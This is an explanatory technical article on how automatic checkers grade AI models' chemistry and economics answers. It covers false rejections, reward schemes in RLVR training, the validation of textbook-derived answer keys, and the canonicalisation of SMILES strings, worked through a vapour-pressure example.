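# Automatic checking of AI reasoning answers in chemistry and economics

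## What automatic answer checking is and what it assumes

In automatic answer checking, a computer program compares an AI model's answer with a stored reference answer and marks the model's answer correct or incorrect. AI developers use the results to score models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and to train models by rewarding them for answers the program accepts. The practice took hold first in mathematics and programming, and has since spread to chemistry, economics and other subjects. In these newer subjects, developers take many of the reference answers from textbooks, papers and web pages, and a correct answer can take many forms.

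### From question to verdict

A check starts from a question and its reference answer. A set of reference answers is an answer key. The model's response is everything it produces, including its reasoning, and usually ends with the final answer. In most checks, only the final answer counts, not the derivation, which is the sequence of steps that led to it.

A checker, which many papers call a verifier, is the program that decides whether an answer is correct. It first has to find the final answer in a response that may run to several pages. Developers make this easier by asking the model to put the answer in a box, using a typesetting command. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source checker for mathematics, searches the response using a list of text patterns, ordered from the most specific answer format to the loosest. If there are several matches, it tries the last one first. It then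 converts the match into an expression for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, and simplifies the format so that 10% becomes 0.1, "x = 1" becomes 1, and 10 cm becomes 10. To compare the result with the reference answer, Math-Verify checks for identical strings and for expressions with the same structure. For numerical answers, it also checks whether the two values agree to a set precision or whether their difference simplifies to zero.

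Rule-based checkers such as Math-Verify use string rules, numerical tolerances (the largest differences from the reference answer that still count as correct) and symbolic algebra. Their rules vary, and *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) shows different checkers treating the same input differently when it has a trailing unit or a percent sign.

The alternative is a model-based checker, a language model that judges whether the response matches the reference. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small checker, with 1.5 billion parameters, to go with a dataset of questions from the web. It reads the question, the reference answer and the final answer of the model being checked, then writes a short comparison and ends with yes or no. It is instructed to compare the two answers without solving the question itself. This saves computing time, but it means that answers are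 judged only against the reference.

### A worked case: two vapour pressures

Ma and colleagues give a chemistry question on which the two types of checker disagreed. A solution of ethanol and 1-propanol has a total vapour pressure of 56.3 torr (760 torr make one atmosphere). The pure liquids have vapour pressures of 100.0 and 37.6 torr respectively, and ethanol's mole fraction (its share of the molecules) is 0.300. The task is to find each substance's partial pressure, which is its contribution to the total.

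The reference answer is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". The model answered in a sentence, giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol. The rule-based checker rejected this answer, and the model-based checker accepted it.

The chemistry takes two lines. Raoult's law, the standard model for an ideal solution, sets the partial pressure of each substance equal to its mole fraction in the liquid times the vapour pressure of the pure substance:

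$$P_{\text{ethanol}} = 0.300 \times 100.0 = 30.0 \text{ torr}$$

$$P_{\text{1-propanol}} = (1 - 0.300) \times 37.6 = 26.32 \text{ torr}$$

The two add up to 56.32 torr, which rounds to the total in the question. The model's answer of 26.32 is therefore right, and the reference's 26.3 is the same value rounded. A strict chemistry teacher might object to the fourth significant digit, since some of the data have only three, but wouldn't call the answer wrong.

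The full sentence, where the reference has only a pair of values, or the extra digit could have caused the rule-based checker to reject the response. The checker in this comparison runs on Math-Verify, whose treatment of digits is deliberate. After Math-Verify rejected 100/3 against a reference of 33.3, a maintainer with the username hynky1999 (2025), in *Allow precission inference from gold*, considered letting the program infer the intended rounding from the reference. The maintainer decided against it because it "could create a lot of false positives", and advised users to tell the model how many decimals to give, which the ethanol question does not do.

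Ma and colleagues chose the case to illustrate the weakness of rules, so it can't be used to estimate how often checkers make errors. It is still useful for defining those errors.

The rule-based verdict is a **false rejection**: a correct answer marked wrong. Papers usually call this a false negative.

A **false acceptance**, or false positive, is a wrong answer marked correct. Suppose a model had swapped the substances and given 26.3 torr for ethanol and 30.0 for 1-propanol. A checker that ignored the order of the numbers would mark the answer correct because the reference contains the same pair.

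*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false positive rate as the probability that the checker accepts an answer given that it is wrong, and the false negative rate as the probability that it rejects an answer given that it is correct. Both are easy to misread as the share of verdicts that are mistaken. Suppose a checker with a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10% grades 1,000 responses to hard questions, 900 of which are wrong. It accepts 18 wrong answers and 90 correct ones, so one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong.

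A **wrong reference** is a reference answer that is incorrect, or correct only under an assumption missing from the question. The ethanol question comes close to the second case. An almost identically worded question appears on the homework-help site Socratic, as *Find the partial pressure in a solution containing ethanol and 1-propanol* (2017). The person answering it gets 30.0 and 26.3 torr, but first has to assume that the solution is ideal and that the mole fraction refers to the liquid rather than the vapour above it.

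The total pressure of 56.3 torr shows that 0.300 is the fraction in the liquid. If it were the fraction in the vapour, 1-propanol would account for 0.700 × 56.3 = 39.4 torr, more than the pure liquid gives off, which is impossible in an ideal solution. Without that total in the question, a solver who took 0.300 as the vapour fraction would get 13.9 and 32.4 torr, which are consistent with each other, and the reference answer would be correct only for people who had guessed the intended reading. Students do meet versions of the problem with different conditions. *Vapor pressures of ethanol and 1 propanol at 35 C* (Lauren K., 2022), posted to a tutoring site, omits the total but gives the temperature and notes that the behaviour is ideal.

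Unlike the other two errors, a wrong reference answer can cause incorrect grading even when the checker works correctly. If the answer key wrongly listed 16.9 and 39.4 torr, the checker would reject every correct response and accept any response with the same mistake.

### What developers do with the verdict

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes using answer checking both to evaluate models and to supply the reward that guides their training. In evaluation, the simpler use, a model's benchmark score is the share of its responses that the checker accepts, and developers and buyers compare models by this score.

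The training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, introduced the name. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checker. In *Tulu 3*, a response earns a fixed reward if the checker verifies that its answer is correct, and zero otherwise.

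Many RLVR systems turn these rewards into learning through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, the checker gives each a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes how far each response stands above or below its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how widely they vary. Training then makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and responses with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If every response in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

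If a perfect checker grades eight responses to the ethanol question, four right and four wrong, the right ones get $A = +1$ and the wrong ones get $A = -1$. If two of the right responses end in 26.32 and the checker rejects them, the two it still accepts rise to $+1.73$ and the other six all get $-0.58$. In that update, training pushes the model away from the two rejected correct responses about as strongly as from the four wrong ones.

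Reward schemes used in practice have more possible scores than one and zero. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,800 economics questions on topics such as auctions, repeated games and voting. For multiple-choice questions, their checker tests the format of the response, extracts the boxed answer, and then looks for an exact match with the reference. An exact match earns 5 points, and a match on the option number alone earns 2. A wrong answer loses 3 points, a format violation loses 4, and a response with no recognisable answer loses 5. A response that picks the right option but breaks the format therefore scores lower than a wrong answer in the correct format.

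Ma and colleagues give an accepted answer 1 point, minus a penalty of up to 0.5 when its length differs from the reference answer's. They subtract 0.5 points when they can't extract an answer. The sentence about ethanol and 1-propanol would therefore earn only 0.5 points even if the model-based checker accepted it, because it is so much longer than "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr".

### Why chemistry and economics are harder to check than school mathematics

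School mathematics suits automatic checking because so many of its answers are a single number. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which extends reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to chemistry, economics and other fields, notes that the average reference answer in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school problems, is one word long. In the paper's own collection of exam questions, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single-term numerical answer that the researchers thought simple rules could check, compared with 45.4% of college-level questions from many subjects.

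The count also understates the difficulty, because a single number in chemistry or economics often depends on things that are not in the number.

Equivalent units can lead a checker to reject a correct answer. Ma and colleagues give a physics question whose reference answer is 4.9 J. Their rule-based checker rejected 4.9 N·m, which is the same amount of work in an equivalent unit. A checker that ignored all units would accept this answer, but it would also accept 30.0 atmospheres for 30.0 torr. Different names for the same thing cause a similar problem. Ethanol is also called ethyl alcohol, and it is written as CCO in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. Economists writing about taxes use "deadweight loss" and "excess burden" for the same thing.

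Some answers also depend on measured quantities. The ethanol question supplies both vapour pressures, but many exercises leave the solver to look up such constants, and the values differ between tables in the last digits. The answer to an economics question about a country's growth in a given year changes when the statistical office revises its figures.

Modelling assumptions can change an answer much more. Raoult's law describes an ideal solution, and Vanderbilt University's lecture notes *L-V Equilibrium in a Binary System* describe it as "far less reliable than ideal gas theory for gases". For a real solution, the notes multiply each term by an activity coefficient, which corrects for how the molecules interact. A solver who used measured coefficients could therefore describe the actual liquid more accurately but fail to match a reference answer based on Raoult's law. In economics, when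 two firms sell an identical product at the same constant cost, the textbook price equals that cost if they compete by setting prices but is higher if they compete by choosing quantities, so a question that mentions only "two competing firms" has no single answer.

A checker can also mark a correct answer wrong because it uses a different sign convention from the reference answer. When a gas expands and does 500 J of work, chemists usually write −500 J and many engineers write +500 J. Economists report the same price elasticity of demand as −1.5 or as 1.5.

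A human grader who knows the course resolves most of this without noticing, but an automatic checker has only the question, a short reference answer and whatever its designers thought to build in.

### The argument behind a verdict

A verdict of "correct" means only that a program found a match between two short pieces of text. People who use these verdicts also conclude that the model reasoned well, that rewarding it will make it reason better, and that a model with more "correct" verdicts is more capable. Drawing those conclusions from a match requires five premises.

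1. The reference answer is correct.
2. The checker accepts all answers equivalent to the reference, and no others. (Two answers are equivalent if they differ in form but are the same answer to the question.)
3. A correct final answer shows correct reasoning.
4. The errors that remain do not mislead training.
5. The errors that remain do not mislead comparisons between models.

Some writers come close to asserting all of these assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, says the key advantage of RLVR is the "absence of reward model error", because a deterministic program replaces the learned model. It makes one exception, for incorrect solutions that pass the check. Gupta and Joshi treat the checker's correctness as an assumption of RLVR, and they trace errors to the reference answer, the extraction of the model's answer, and the comparison between the two.

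Treating a correct answer as a sign of correct reasoning is more a working convention than a belief. Su and colleagues explain that researchers usually count a solution as correct if its final answer is, because reliable checking of individual steps remains an open problem. How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. For example, a response that mistook 0.300 for a mass fraction and then forgot to convert it would still reach exactly the correct answers, 30.0 and 26.3 torr. Accepting that response is a false positive by Gupta and Joshi's definitions if the aim is sound chemistry, but it is not an error if the aim is only correct answers.

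The premises about training and comparison do not require the checker to be right every time. Training might still work despite many mistakes if they were random, and a ranking of models would stay the same if every model lost the same number of points. Systematic mistakes would cause problems. If two models knew the same chemistry, but one rounded to the precision of the data and the other wrote out every digit, a checker that rejects the unrounded 26.32 would rank the first model higher.

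## How reference answers taken from texts are validated

Automatic checking assumes that the reference answer is correct. An answer taken from a book or paper can go wrong in at least four ways. Scanning software can misread a digit, so that 37.6 torr becomes 31.6. The number can lose context it needs, such as the fact that the 0.300 in the ethanol question refers to the liquid. The source itself can be wrong. And if developers use language models to check the answers, the models can all make the same mistake, so that their agreement seems to confirm a wrong answer.

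The strength of validation depends mostly on whether a person or a program works out the answer again without first seeing the reference answer. The largest dataset discussed here was not checked this way.

### From scanned book to answer key

In *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) turned university textbooks into TextbookReasoning, a dataset of 651,840 questions in seven subjects. They combined it with parts of two other datasets to make MegaScience, a training collection of 1.25 million questions. They chose textbooks because other developers took their answers from web pages, which now contain a lot of AI-generated text, or from language models, which sometimes make things up. Experts write textbooks with care, and Fan and colleagues call the resulting reference answers "truthful".

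Language models carried out most steps in the pipeline. The researchers downloaded PDFs from the web and left out books whose metadata marked them as restricted. Llama 3.3, an open language model from Meta, sorted the rest by subject and level. That left about 12,800 books, of which 1,017 were on chemistry and 158 on economics. Text-recognition software then turned the pages into plain text.

Llama 3.3 then searched the text for questions with answers, in chunks of 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), using two standards. Under the strict standard, a question qualified only if it took several steps of reasoning and the text gave the full solution. Under the loose one, any complete question and answer qualified, and the model could turn a plain statement of a principle into a question. Nearly all of the pairs came from the loose standard, including 70,756 of 72,735 in chemistry and 1,851 of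 1,945 in economics.

Chunking can separate a question from its answer or from context needed to solve it. Many textbooks print the answers to exercises at the back, hundreds of pages from the questions, so no chunk contains both. A table of constants, or an assumption of ideal behaviour stated once for the whole chapter, may also be in a different chunk from the question. Under the loose instructions, the model must include any diagrams the text mentions and describe them if they aren't visible. Llama 3.3 can't process images, so it would have to guess the curves in a supply-and-demand graph from the caption.

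After removing near-duplicates, Fan and colleagues gave each pair and the chunk it came from to a second model, DeepSeek-V3. They told it to rewrite the question to stand alone, compare the answer with the chunk, and correct the answer where the two differed. If an answer had no explanation, DeepSeek-V3 had to add the steps leading to that answer, "as a teacher would".

This repairs some lost context and catches copying errors made by Llama 3.3. It is much less effective against errors in the chunk itself. If the scan or the book has the wrong number, DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with a text that contains the same wrong number, and the instruction to add steps can make the wrong answer look more credible. In the ethanol example, the wrong key is 16.9 and 39.4 torr. A model instructed to add steps leading to those values can easily do so by multiplying the total pressure of 56.3 torr by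 0.300 and by 0.700. The result looks like a worked solution, although the answer is physically impossible. DeepSeek-V3 might detect the error, but its instructions don't require it to solve the question independently.

Llama 3.3 then filtered the rewritten pairs, this time without the source text. It was instructed to remove a pair if the answer contradicted itself, the question referred to something missing (such as "equation (8.75)"), or there was no real answer. The instructions' example of a contradiction is an answer that gives 2 + 2 as 4 by one method and 5 by another. An answer that gave 5 throughout would not meet any of these criteria, because the filter doesn't involve recomputing anything. The filter removed about 5% of the questions.

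| Stage | Chemistry | Economics | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted pairs | 72,735 | 1,945 | 945,683 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 39,984 | 1,790 | 767,893 |
| After rewriting and filtering | 37,890 | 1,725 | 728,767 |
| After removing overlap with benchmarks | 32,157 | 1,296 | 651,840 |

The last stage removes questions that paraphrase items in well-known benchmarks, so that models don't train on test questions. It doesn't check whether the answers are correct.

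### Why better training results don't show that the answers are right

As evidence of their data's quality, Fan and colleagues offer the benchmark scores of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, that they trained to imitate the solutions in TextbookReasoning.

Fan and colleagues compared a model trained on the full dataset with models trained on three selections of 297,600 questions each. One selection kept the questions that drew the longest responses, one kept those of moderate difficulty, and one was random. The model trained on the full dataset averaged 58.3%, and the others averaged between 56.2% and 56.7%. They take this as a sign that the dataset contains few low-quality questions. But a random selection should have about the same share of wrong answers as the full dataset, and the model trained on it also scored about two points lower, so the simpler explanation is that more data helped.

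The comparison between selections is slightly more informative. To select for difficulty, the researchers had a model grade 16 attempts at each question against the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 10. They dropped questions with an average below 1 as possibly faulty and those above 9 as too easy. This selection beat the random one by half a point. Such a small difference could mean that the dataset has few wrong answers, or that a small model learns about as well from a neat solution with a wrong number in it as from a correct one.

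Another experiment left out the rewriting by DeepSeek-V3, and the average score fell from 58.3% to 13.2%. On the subject-specific tests, which are nearly all multiple-choice, it fell from 65% to 20%, which is less than a model would get by guessing. Errors in the textbooks would not explain a score that low. More likely, the model had stopped producing answers in a form that the checker could grade. The rewriting clearly matters for training, but mostly because it shows the model what a solution looks like.

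The chemistry results show most plainly the problem with using training gains as evidence that reference answers are correct. On ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark, the model trained on TextbookReasoning scored 51.0%. The same base model scored 52.6% after training on NaturalReasoning, a dataset that a language model synthesized from web sources. If training gains measured correctness, the textbook answers would be less correct than NaturalReasoning's, but few people would conclude that from a gap of 1.6 points. The evaluation has no comparable result for economics, because none of its 15 benchmarks is devoted to that subject.

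Fan and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, but they suggest their reference answers as a source of "reliable rewards" for it. Wrong answers matter more in that use, because a checker uses only the last line of a worked solution. A model that imitates the whole solution can still learn something from it when the last line is wrong.

### Filtering by what a model can solve

To build the General-Reasoner dataset, Ma and colleagues started with about 5 million web-crawled items from sites such as StackExchange, where users answer each other's questions. They traced the items back to their original pages and dropped those without a clearly identifiable human-written answer. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to select questions with short, checkable answers, which left about a million. Finally, they removed mathematics questions below university level so that mathematics would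 not dominate the set.

Ma and colleagues describe the remaining answers as verified by humans. It would be safer to say that humans wrote them. The person who answered the ethanol question on Socratic got the right numbers, but no one else had to check the work before it went online.

The last step tested the reference answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, wrote eight solutions to each question. If none matched the reference answer, Ma and colleagues dropped the question as probably ambiguous or damaged. If all eight matched, they dropped it as too easy. About 230,000 questions remained.

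How well this works depends on a single number for each question: the probability $p$ that one solution matches the reference. The eight solutions are separate attempts, so the chance that the question survives is

$$P(\text{kept}) = 1 - (1-p)^8 - p^8$$

where the second term is the chance that all eight fail and the third is the chance that all eight succeed.

| Chance that one solution matches | Dropped because all fail | Dropped because all match | Kept |
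|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| 10% | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| 30% | 6% | 0% | 94% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 80% | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| 95% | 0% | 66% | 34% |

The all-fail test discards a question when all eight of the model's attempts fail to match the reference, whether or not the reference is right. A hard question with a correct reference that the model matches 5% of the time has a $0.95^8$ = 66% chance of being discarded. A question with a wrong reference that the model reproduces 30% of the time, because it reflects a common mistake, has a $1 - 0.7^8$ = 94% chance of being kept.

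The filter still removes a lot of bad data. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 900 have correct references that the model matches half of the time. Of the 100 wrong references, 70 are scanning errors that no solution ever matches, and 30 are common mistakes that the model makes 30% of the time. The filter removes all 70 scanning errors but keeps about 28 of the common mistakes, along with 893 of the correct references. This reduces the share of wrong references from 10% to 3%. However, every wrong reference that remains is one the model tends to produce anyway, so training on them would reinforce mistakes the model already makes.

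The result also depends on which model writes the solutions. A stronger model might solve the hard question 50% of the time instead of 5%, which would reduce the chance of discarding the question from 66% to under 1%. Many more questions would also be too easy for it. A solution counts as a failure whenever the comparison with the reference fails, so questions whose answers can take many forms are more likely to be discarded, even if the model solves them.

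### Solving the problem again

The agreement filter keeps the original reference answer regardless of the answers in the eight solutions. A stronger method is to derive the answer again and find the cause of any difference. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* for AtmosCoder-Bench, a benchmark of 436 problems from 13 textbooks. The evidence is from atmospheric science rather than chemistry proper, although 51 of the problems are on atmospheric chemistry.

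Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each derived the answer from the problem text alone. One of the derivations was a short program, which became the stored solution. The three answers had to agree on every part of the question. If the book had a solutions manual, they also had to match the printed answer. Otherwise, the agreed value became the reference. When the models' answers differed from the book's, the team looked for misprints and corrected and logged any it found. Disagreements between the models usually came from damaged text, which the team repaired or discarded.

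An automatic test then checked for programs that had the answer written into them or ignored some of their inputs. Finally, an expert re-derived the computation for each of the 436 problems and read its final text, program and answer.

This check catches most scanning errors. If the software misreads a number in the question, the models' answer no longer matches the printed one. If there is no printed answer, the misreading does little harm, because the new reference answer is correct for the misread question. Errors in the book also cause a mismatch, provided the models solve the problem correctly. Lost context is harder to detect, because a missing assumption shows up only if the models fill the gap in different ways. For the ethanol question, all three would probably assume an ideal solution without saying so.

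#### An older answer key under the same test

Ran and colleagues also tried their method on AtmosSci-Bench, an earlier multiple-choice benchmark by other researchers, which has 67 question templates with ten sets of numbers for each. They flagged a template only if two models independently judged it faulty and two models that solved it without seeing the answer key either agreed on a different answer or disagreed with each other. This flagged 21 templates. A final check cleared two whose keys were correct but in a different unit, leaving 19, or 28% of the templates. In nine of these, both solvers contradicted the key. The other ten look more like unclear questions than wrong keys.

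The team then compared scores with and without the 19 templates. In one version of the test, models picked from four options. In the other, they had to compute the answer, and a program accepted any result within 5% of the reference answer.

| Model | Computing, all 670 questions | Computing, 480 unflagged | Choosing, all 670 | Choosing, 480 unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 78.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% |
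| GPT-5.5 | 49.6% | 66.0% | 80.1% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43.3% | 57.7% | 88.1% | 90.0% |

Part of the rise in the computing scores comes from how the audit selects questions. It removes those on which strong models could not reproduce the answer key, so strong models were bound to do better on the rest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models used in the audit. An expert inspected every flagged template by hand, which keeps the procedure from being circular.

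The difference between the two versions is harder to dismiss. Going by the percentages in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the key on about 14% of the 190 flagged questions when it had to compute the answer, and on about 89% when it could choose from options. Ran and colleagues read the responses and found that models often computed the same value as before and, when it wasn't among the options, picked the nearest one. Multiple-choice scores can therefore be high despite a faulty key, and a developer who saw only those scores would have little reason to suspect the key.

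#### When the models agree on the wrong answer

Derivation by several models has a serious weakness, because the models can make the same mistake. One problem in AtmosCoder-Bench asks for effective gravity, which is gravity adjusted for the Earth's rotation. Ran and colleagues tested 16 model configurations on it three times each. Of the 48 runs, 27 gave the same wrong value and at most nine gave the right one. On a problem about the density of saturated water vapour, 21 runs dropped the same term from the formula.

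Three of the 48 effective-gravity runs, drawn at random, would all give the same wrong value about 17% of the time and the right value at most 0.5% of the time. A rule that accepts any answer three models agree on would therefore accept the wrong value at least 30 times as often as the right one. The three models used to build the benchmark would presumably do better, because the 48 runs include weak models. Still, Ran and colleagues give this risk as one of their reasons for relying on the printed answer wherever one exists.

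Such agreement is most likely where a familiar method doesn't apply. The team altered 67 problems by changing one condition so that the standard approach fails, and recorded in advance the wrong value it would produce. In the clearest case, seven of nine configurations returned exactly that value. In chemistry, a similar problem would involve a solution so far from ideal that Raoult's law gives the wrong pressure. In economics, it might involve firms that compete by quantity, with wording that suggests price competition. In these cases, three models could all disagree with a book's correct answer.

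The method also shares a drawback with the filter of Ma and colleagues. A problem without a printed answer could enter the benchmark only if the models solved it. Ran and colleagues also dropped every question with several defensible answers, although they acknowledge that many real problems in their field are like this.

### Chemists who answer before they read the paper

People can also derive the answers independently. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,180 multiple-choice questions from 383 chemistry papers. Each question shows a drawing of a molecule or reaction, states an observed effect, and offers four explanations that attribute the effect to different parts of the structure. For instance, a molecule may resist oxidation because bulky groups next to its OH group block the attack. The correct option comes from the source paper, and a language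 model only rewords it.

Chemistry papers leave much of the context for the reader to work out. Text and drawings refer to each other through labels such as "compound 4b", and neighbouring compounds may differ by a single group of atoms. In a test on 100 papers, half of the passages that a model retrieved for a structure were about a different compound when the model didn't have the label. With the label, 24% still were, so the pipeline includes a separate check for mismatches. Of 24,302 usable structures, only 1,264 came with a passage that explained an effect, and 1,180 of the resulting questions passed a final screening by a language model.

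Chen and colleagues then asked eight chemists, five of them faculty members, to answer 600 of the questions. The chemists saw the supporting passage from the paper only after they had answered. At least five of the eight chose the paper's answer on 94.0% of the questions, and it received the most votes on 99.7%. Individually, the chemists averaged only 73.3% correct.

Those two results are compatible because the chemists usually made different mistakes. On 414 questions, two or three of the eight answered incorrectly, and on 78% of those questions they chose different wrong options. If another explanation had been as good as the official one, the chemists who rejected the official one should have tended to choose it.

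The chemists' votes are convincing evidence about the answer because they voted before seeing it or any argument for it. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, was given the answer when it wrote the explanations for TextbookReasoning, and people also find an answer more plausible after reading an argument for it. The chemists' votes would expose a passage matched to the wrong compound, or a question that can't be answered without the rest of the paper.

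A vote among chemists can't reveal an error that the whole field shares, because the chemists will make the same mistake as the paper. The vote also shows only which of four explanations the chemists think is best, which is easier to judge than whether that explanation is true.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. One of the chemists, a specialist in organic and medicinal chemistry, scored 94.1% on questions from his own field and 42.3% on the rest, so his rejection of an answer outside his field is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The 36 questions on which fewer than five chemists chose the paper's answer may therefore have faulty keys or may be difficult. Answer keys written by experts can also be wrong, as audits of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam have found.

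### Testing extracted values against physical law

Research papers are a harder source than textbooks, because they report measurements that nobody can re-derive from the text. Vepreva, Razlivina and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Systems in Automated Scientific Information Extraction with ChemX*, measured how well AI systems extract such data from chemistry papers. On a dataset about metal complexes, 45% of the values GPT-5 extracted were correct, and it found only 18% of those it should have. A system designed for one type of nanomaterial reached 90% and 74%, but only on that type. None of the systems could reliably extract molecules as SMILES, because they had no tool for converting drawings of molecules into text. On the nanomaterial papers, converting the PDFs to structured text first raised the share of values GPT-5 found from 53% to 75%. The test used only a few articles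 and the models of 2025, so the exact figures won't hold for long.

Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, studied what kinds of errors such extraction produces and how to catch them. They were building a materials science database of electro-optic coefficients, which describe how much a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light. Anyone who writes exam questions from papers would store the same sort of numbers.

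GPT-4o extracted 816 candidate values from 43 papers. An automatic gate accepted 414 of them, held 215 for review and rejected 187. The most common problem, found in 195 cases, was a corrupted, missing or unrecognisable label for the coefficient a number refers to. Another 86 values were quoted from earlier work, and a less thorough system would have stored them as new measurements.

More worryingly, some defective values were accepted. Manoj and colleagues had hand-compiled reference values for three of the papers, and 30 of the 112 values accepted from those papers were defective. Eleven had the right number but the wrong label, and four were ten times too small because of a unit error. Elsewhere in the project, "5 kV/cm" was recorded as a temperature of 5 K, and a coefficient of 110 recorded for one crystal was actually the name of a direction in the crystal. Checking only that the digits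 matched the page would have missed nearly all of these errors.

Manoj and colleagues propose five layers of checks, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

- **Form and source.** Does the value have a valid label and unit, and does it appear word for word in the paper? This catches invented values, but a well-formed wrong number gets through.
- **Physics.** Is the value possible, and does it fit the other values in the same paper? This works even for something that only one paper reports, but it misses errors smaller than the uncertainty of the measurement.
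- **Agreement between papers.** This needs at least three reports, and it fails if later papers copied the error from an earlier one.
- **Agreement with a model's prediction.** This can flag an isolated value, but it can't distinguish an error from a material that really is unusual.
- **Human review** of whatever the other layers flag.

In the audit, simple checks that needed no reference values caught 21 of the 30 defective values. The most useful check used crystal symmetry, which requires certain coefficients to be zero, so any nonzero value for them must be an error. The checks also flagged five of the 64 values that matched the hand-compiled reference completely. In a separate test on data with known errors, the combined layers found 81% of the errors, and 85% of the values they flagged were wrong.

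The physics layer would help most with chemistry answer keys, since agreement among models or other books can't override it. Charge and mass have to balance, and fractions must lie between zero and one. The faulty ethanol key shows that one such rule may not be enough. Its two pressures, 16.9 and 39.4 torr, add up to the correct total, so a check of the sum would pass them. Catching the error requires a second rule, the 37.6 torr limit set by pure 1-propanol, which the 39.4 torr figure exceeds.

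Scientific laws can't be used to recover a measurement condition that nobody recorded. Among 232 accepted electro-optic records, 39% had at least one counterpart with the same material, coefficient, source paper and recorded conditions but a value that differed by more than 10%. Both values may be correct measurements made under different conditions. If such a pair were turned into exam questions, the same question would have two different reference answers.

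None of these stronger checks covered economics. Economics has fewer laws to test an answer against, although accounting rules would help, since budget shares must add up to one and a country's exports and imports must be consistent with its GDP. Checking anything else requires someone to solve the problem again. At 15 minutes a question, one economist could re-derive all 1,296 economics answers in TextbookReasoning in about eight working weeks. One chemist would need four years for the 32,157 chemistry answers, but only 75 hours for a random sample of 300. If 5% of the sample were wrong, the error rate for the full set would probably be within 2.5 percentage points of that.

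## When two chemistry answers count as the same

Even with a correct answer key, a checker has to decide which answers match it. Two molecules are the same answer if they have the same atoms joined by the same bonds and, where the question asks for it, the same arrangement in space. Two quantities are the same answer if they differ, when expressed in the same unit, by no more than could result from the data and the method. Software can reliably compare most molecules, but quantities are harder to compare because few answer keys record how much difference is reasonable.

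### Turning SMILES into a standard form

A SMILES string lists a molecule's atoms in whatever order the writer visits them, so most molecules have several correct spellings. Ethanol is CCO if the writer starts at the end of the carbon chain, OCC from the oxygen, and C(O)C from the middle, with brackets around the branch. A program that compares text would treat these as three different answers.

To compare molecules written as SMILES strings, chemistry software such as RDKit, an open-source library, first converts each string into a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and fills in the hydrogens that SMILES leaves out. It then ranks the atoms by a rule that ignores their order in the string.

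The software first labels each atom by its element, charge, hydrogens and number of neighbours. In ethanol, the three labels already differ. In pentane, a chain of five carbons, the three inner carbons start with the same label, so the software compares their neighbours. The central carbon sits between two inner carbons, while the other two each have an end carbon on one side, so the central carbon gets a different label. The software repeats this process until it can't tell any more atoms apart. The two end carbons of pentane always share a label, but because the molecule is symmetrical, either can come first.

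Finally, the software writes a new string, using the ranks to choose where to start and which branch to follow. CCO, OCC and C(O)C all become CCO, the canonical SMILES for ethanol. Other programs may rank atoms differently, so both answers have to go through the same program. An alternative is InChI, an identifier with a single official algorithm. *Logos* (2026), which describes a system for designing molecules, uses both RDKit and InChI to compare a proposed molecule with the reference.

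Some developers skip canonicalisation during training to save computing time. In *MolGVR*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn written descriptions into molecules. To avoid running RDKit on every response during reinforcement learning, they gave credit for accuracy only if the answer's text matched the reference exactly. When they evaluated the model, they canonicalised the molecules first. An answer of OCC for a reference of CCO would therefore count as correct in evaluation but earn nothing for accuracy in training. They had already trained the model to imitate the reference strings, which probably made such mismatches less common.

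### Cases that a standard form leaves open

Some molecules have the same atoms and bonds but differ in how the atoms are arranged in space, which is called stereochemistry. In but-2-ene, the two end carbons can lie on the same side of the double bond or on opposite sides. The SMILES string C/C=C/C specifies opposite sides, while CC=CC does not specify the arrangement. RDKit gives them different canonical strings, so a checker that requires an exact match rejects one when the reference is the other.

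Whether it is fair to mark CC=CC and C/C=C/C as different answers depends on the question and the answer key. If the question asks for a specific form, CC=CC is incomplete. If the dataset lost the slashes between the paper and the answer key, C/C=C/C is a better answer than the reference. A developer can tell the software to ignore stereochemistry, but it will then accept mirror images as the same molecule, even when they have different properties. One form of carvone smells of spearmint, for example, and its mirror image smells of caraway. Tan and colleagues show a case where the model proposed the right skeleton with the wrong handedness, although the description specified the handedness. A checker that ignored stereochemistry would have missed the error.

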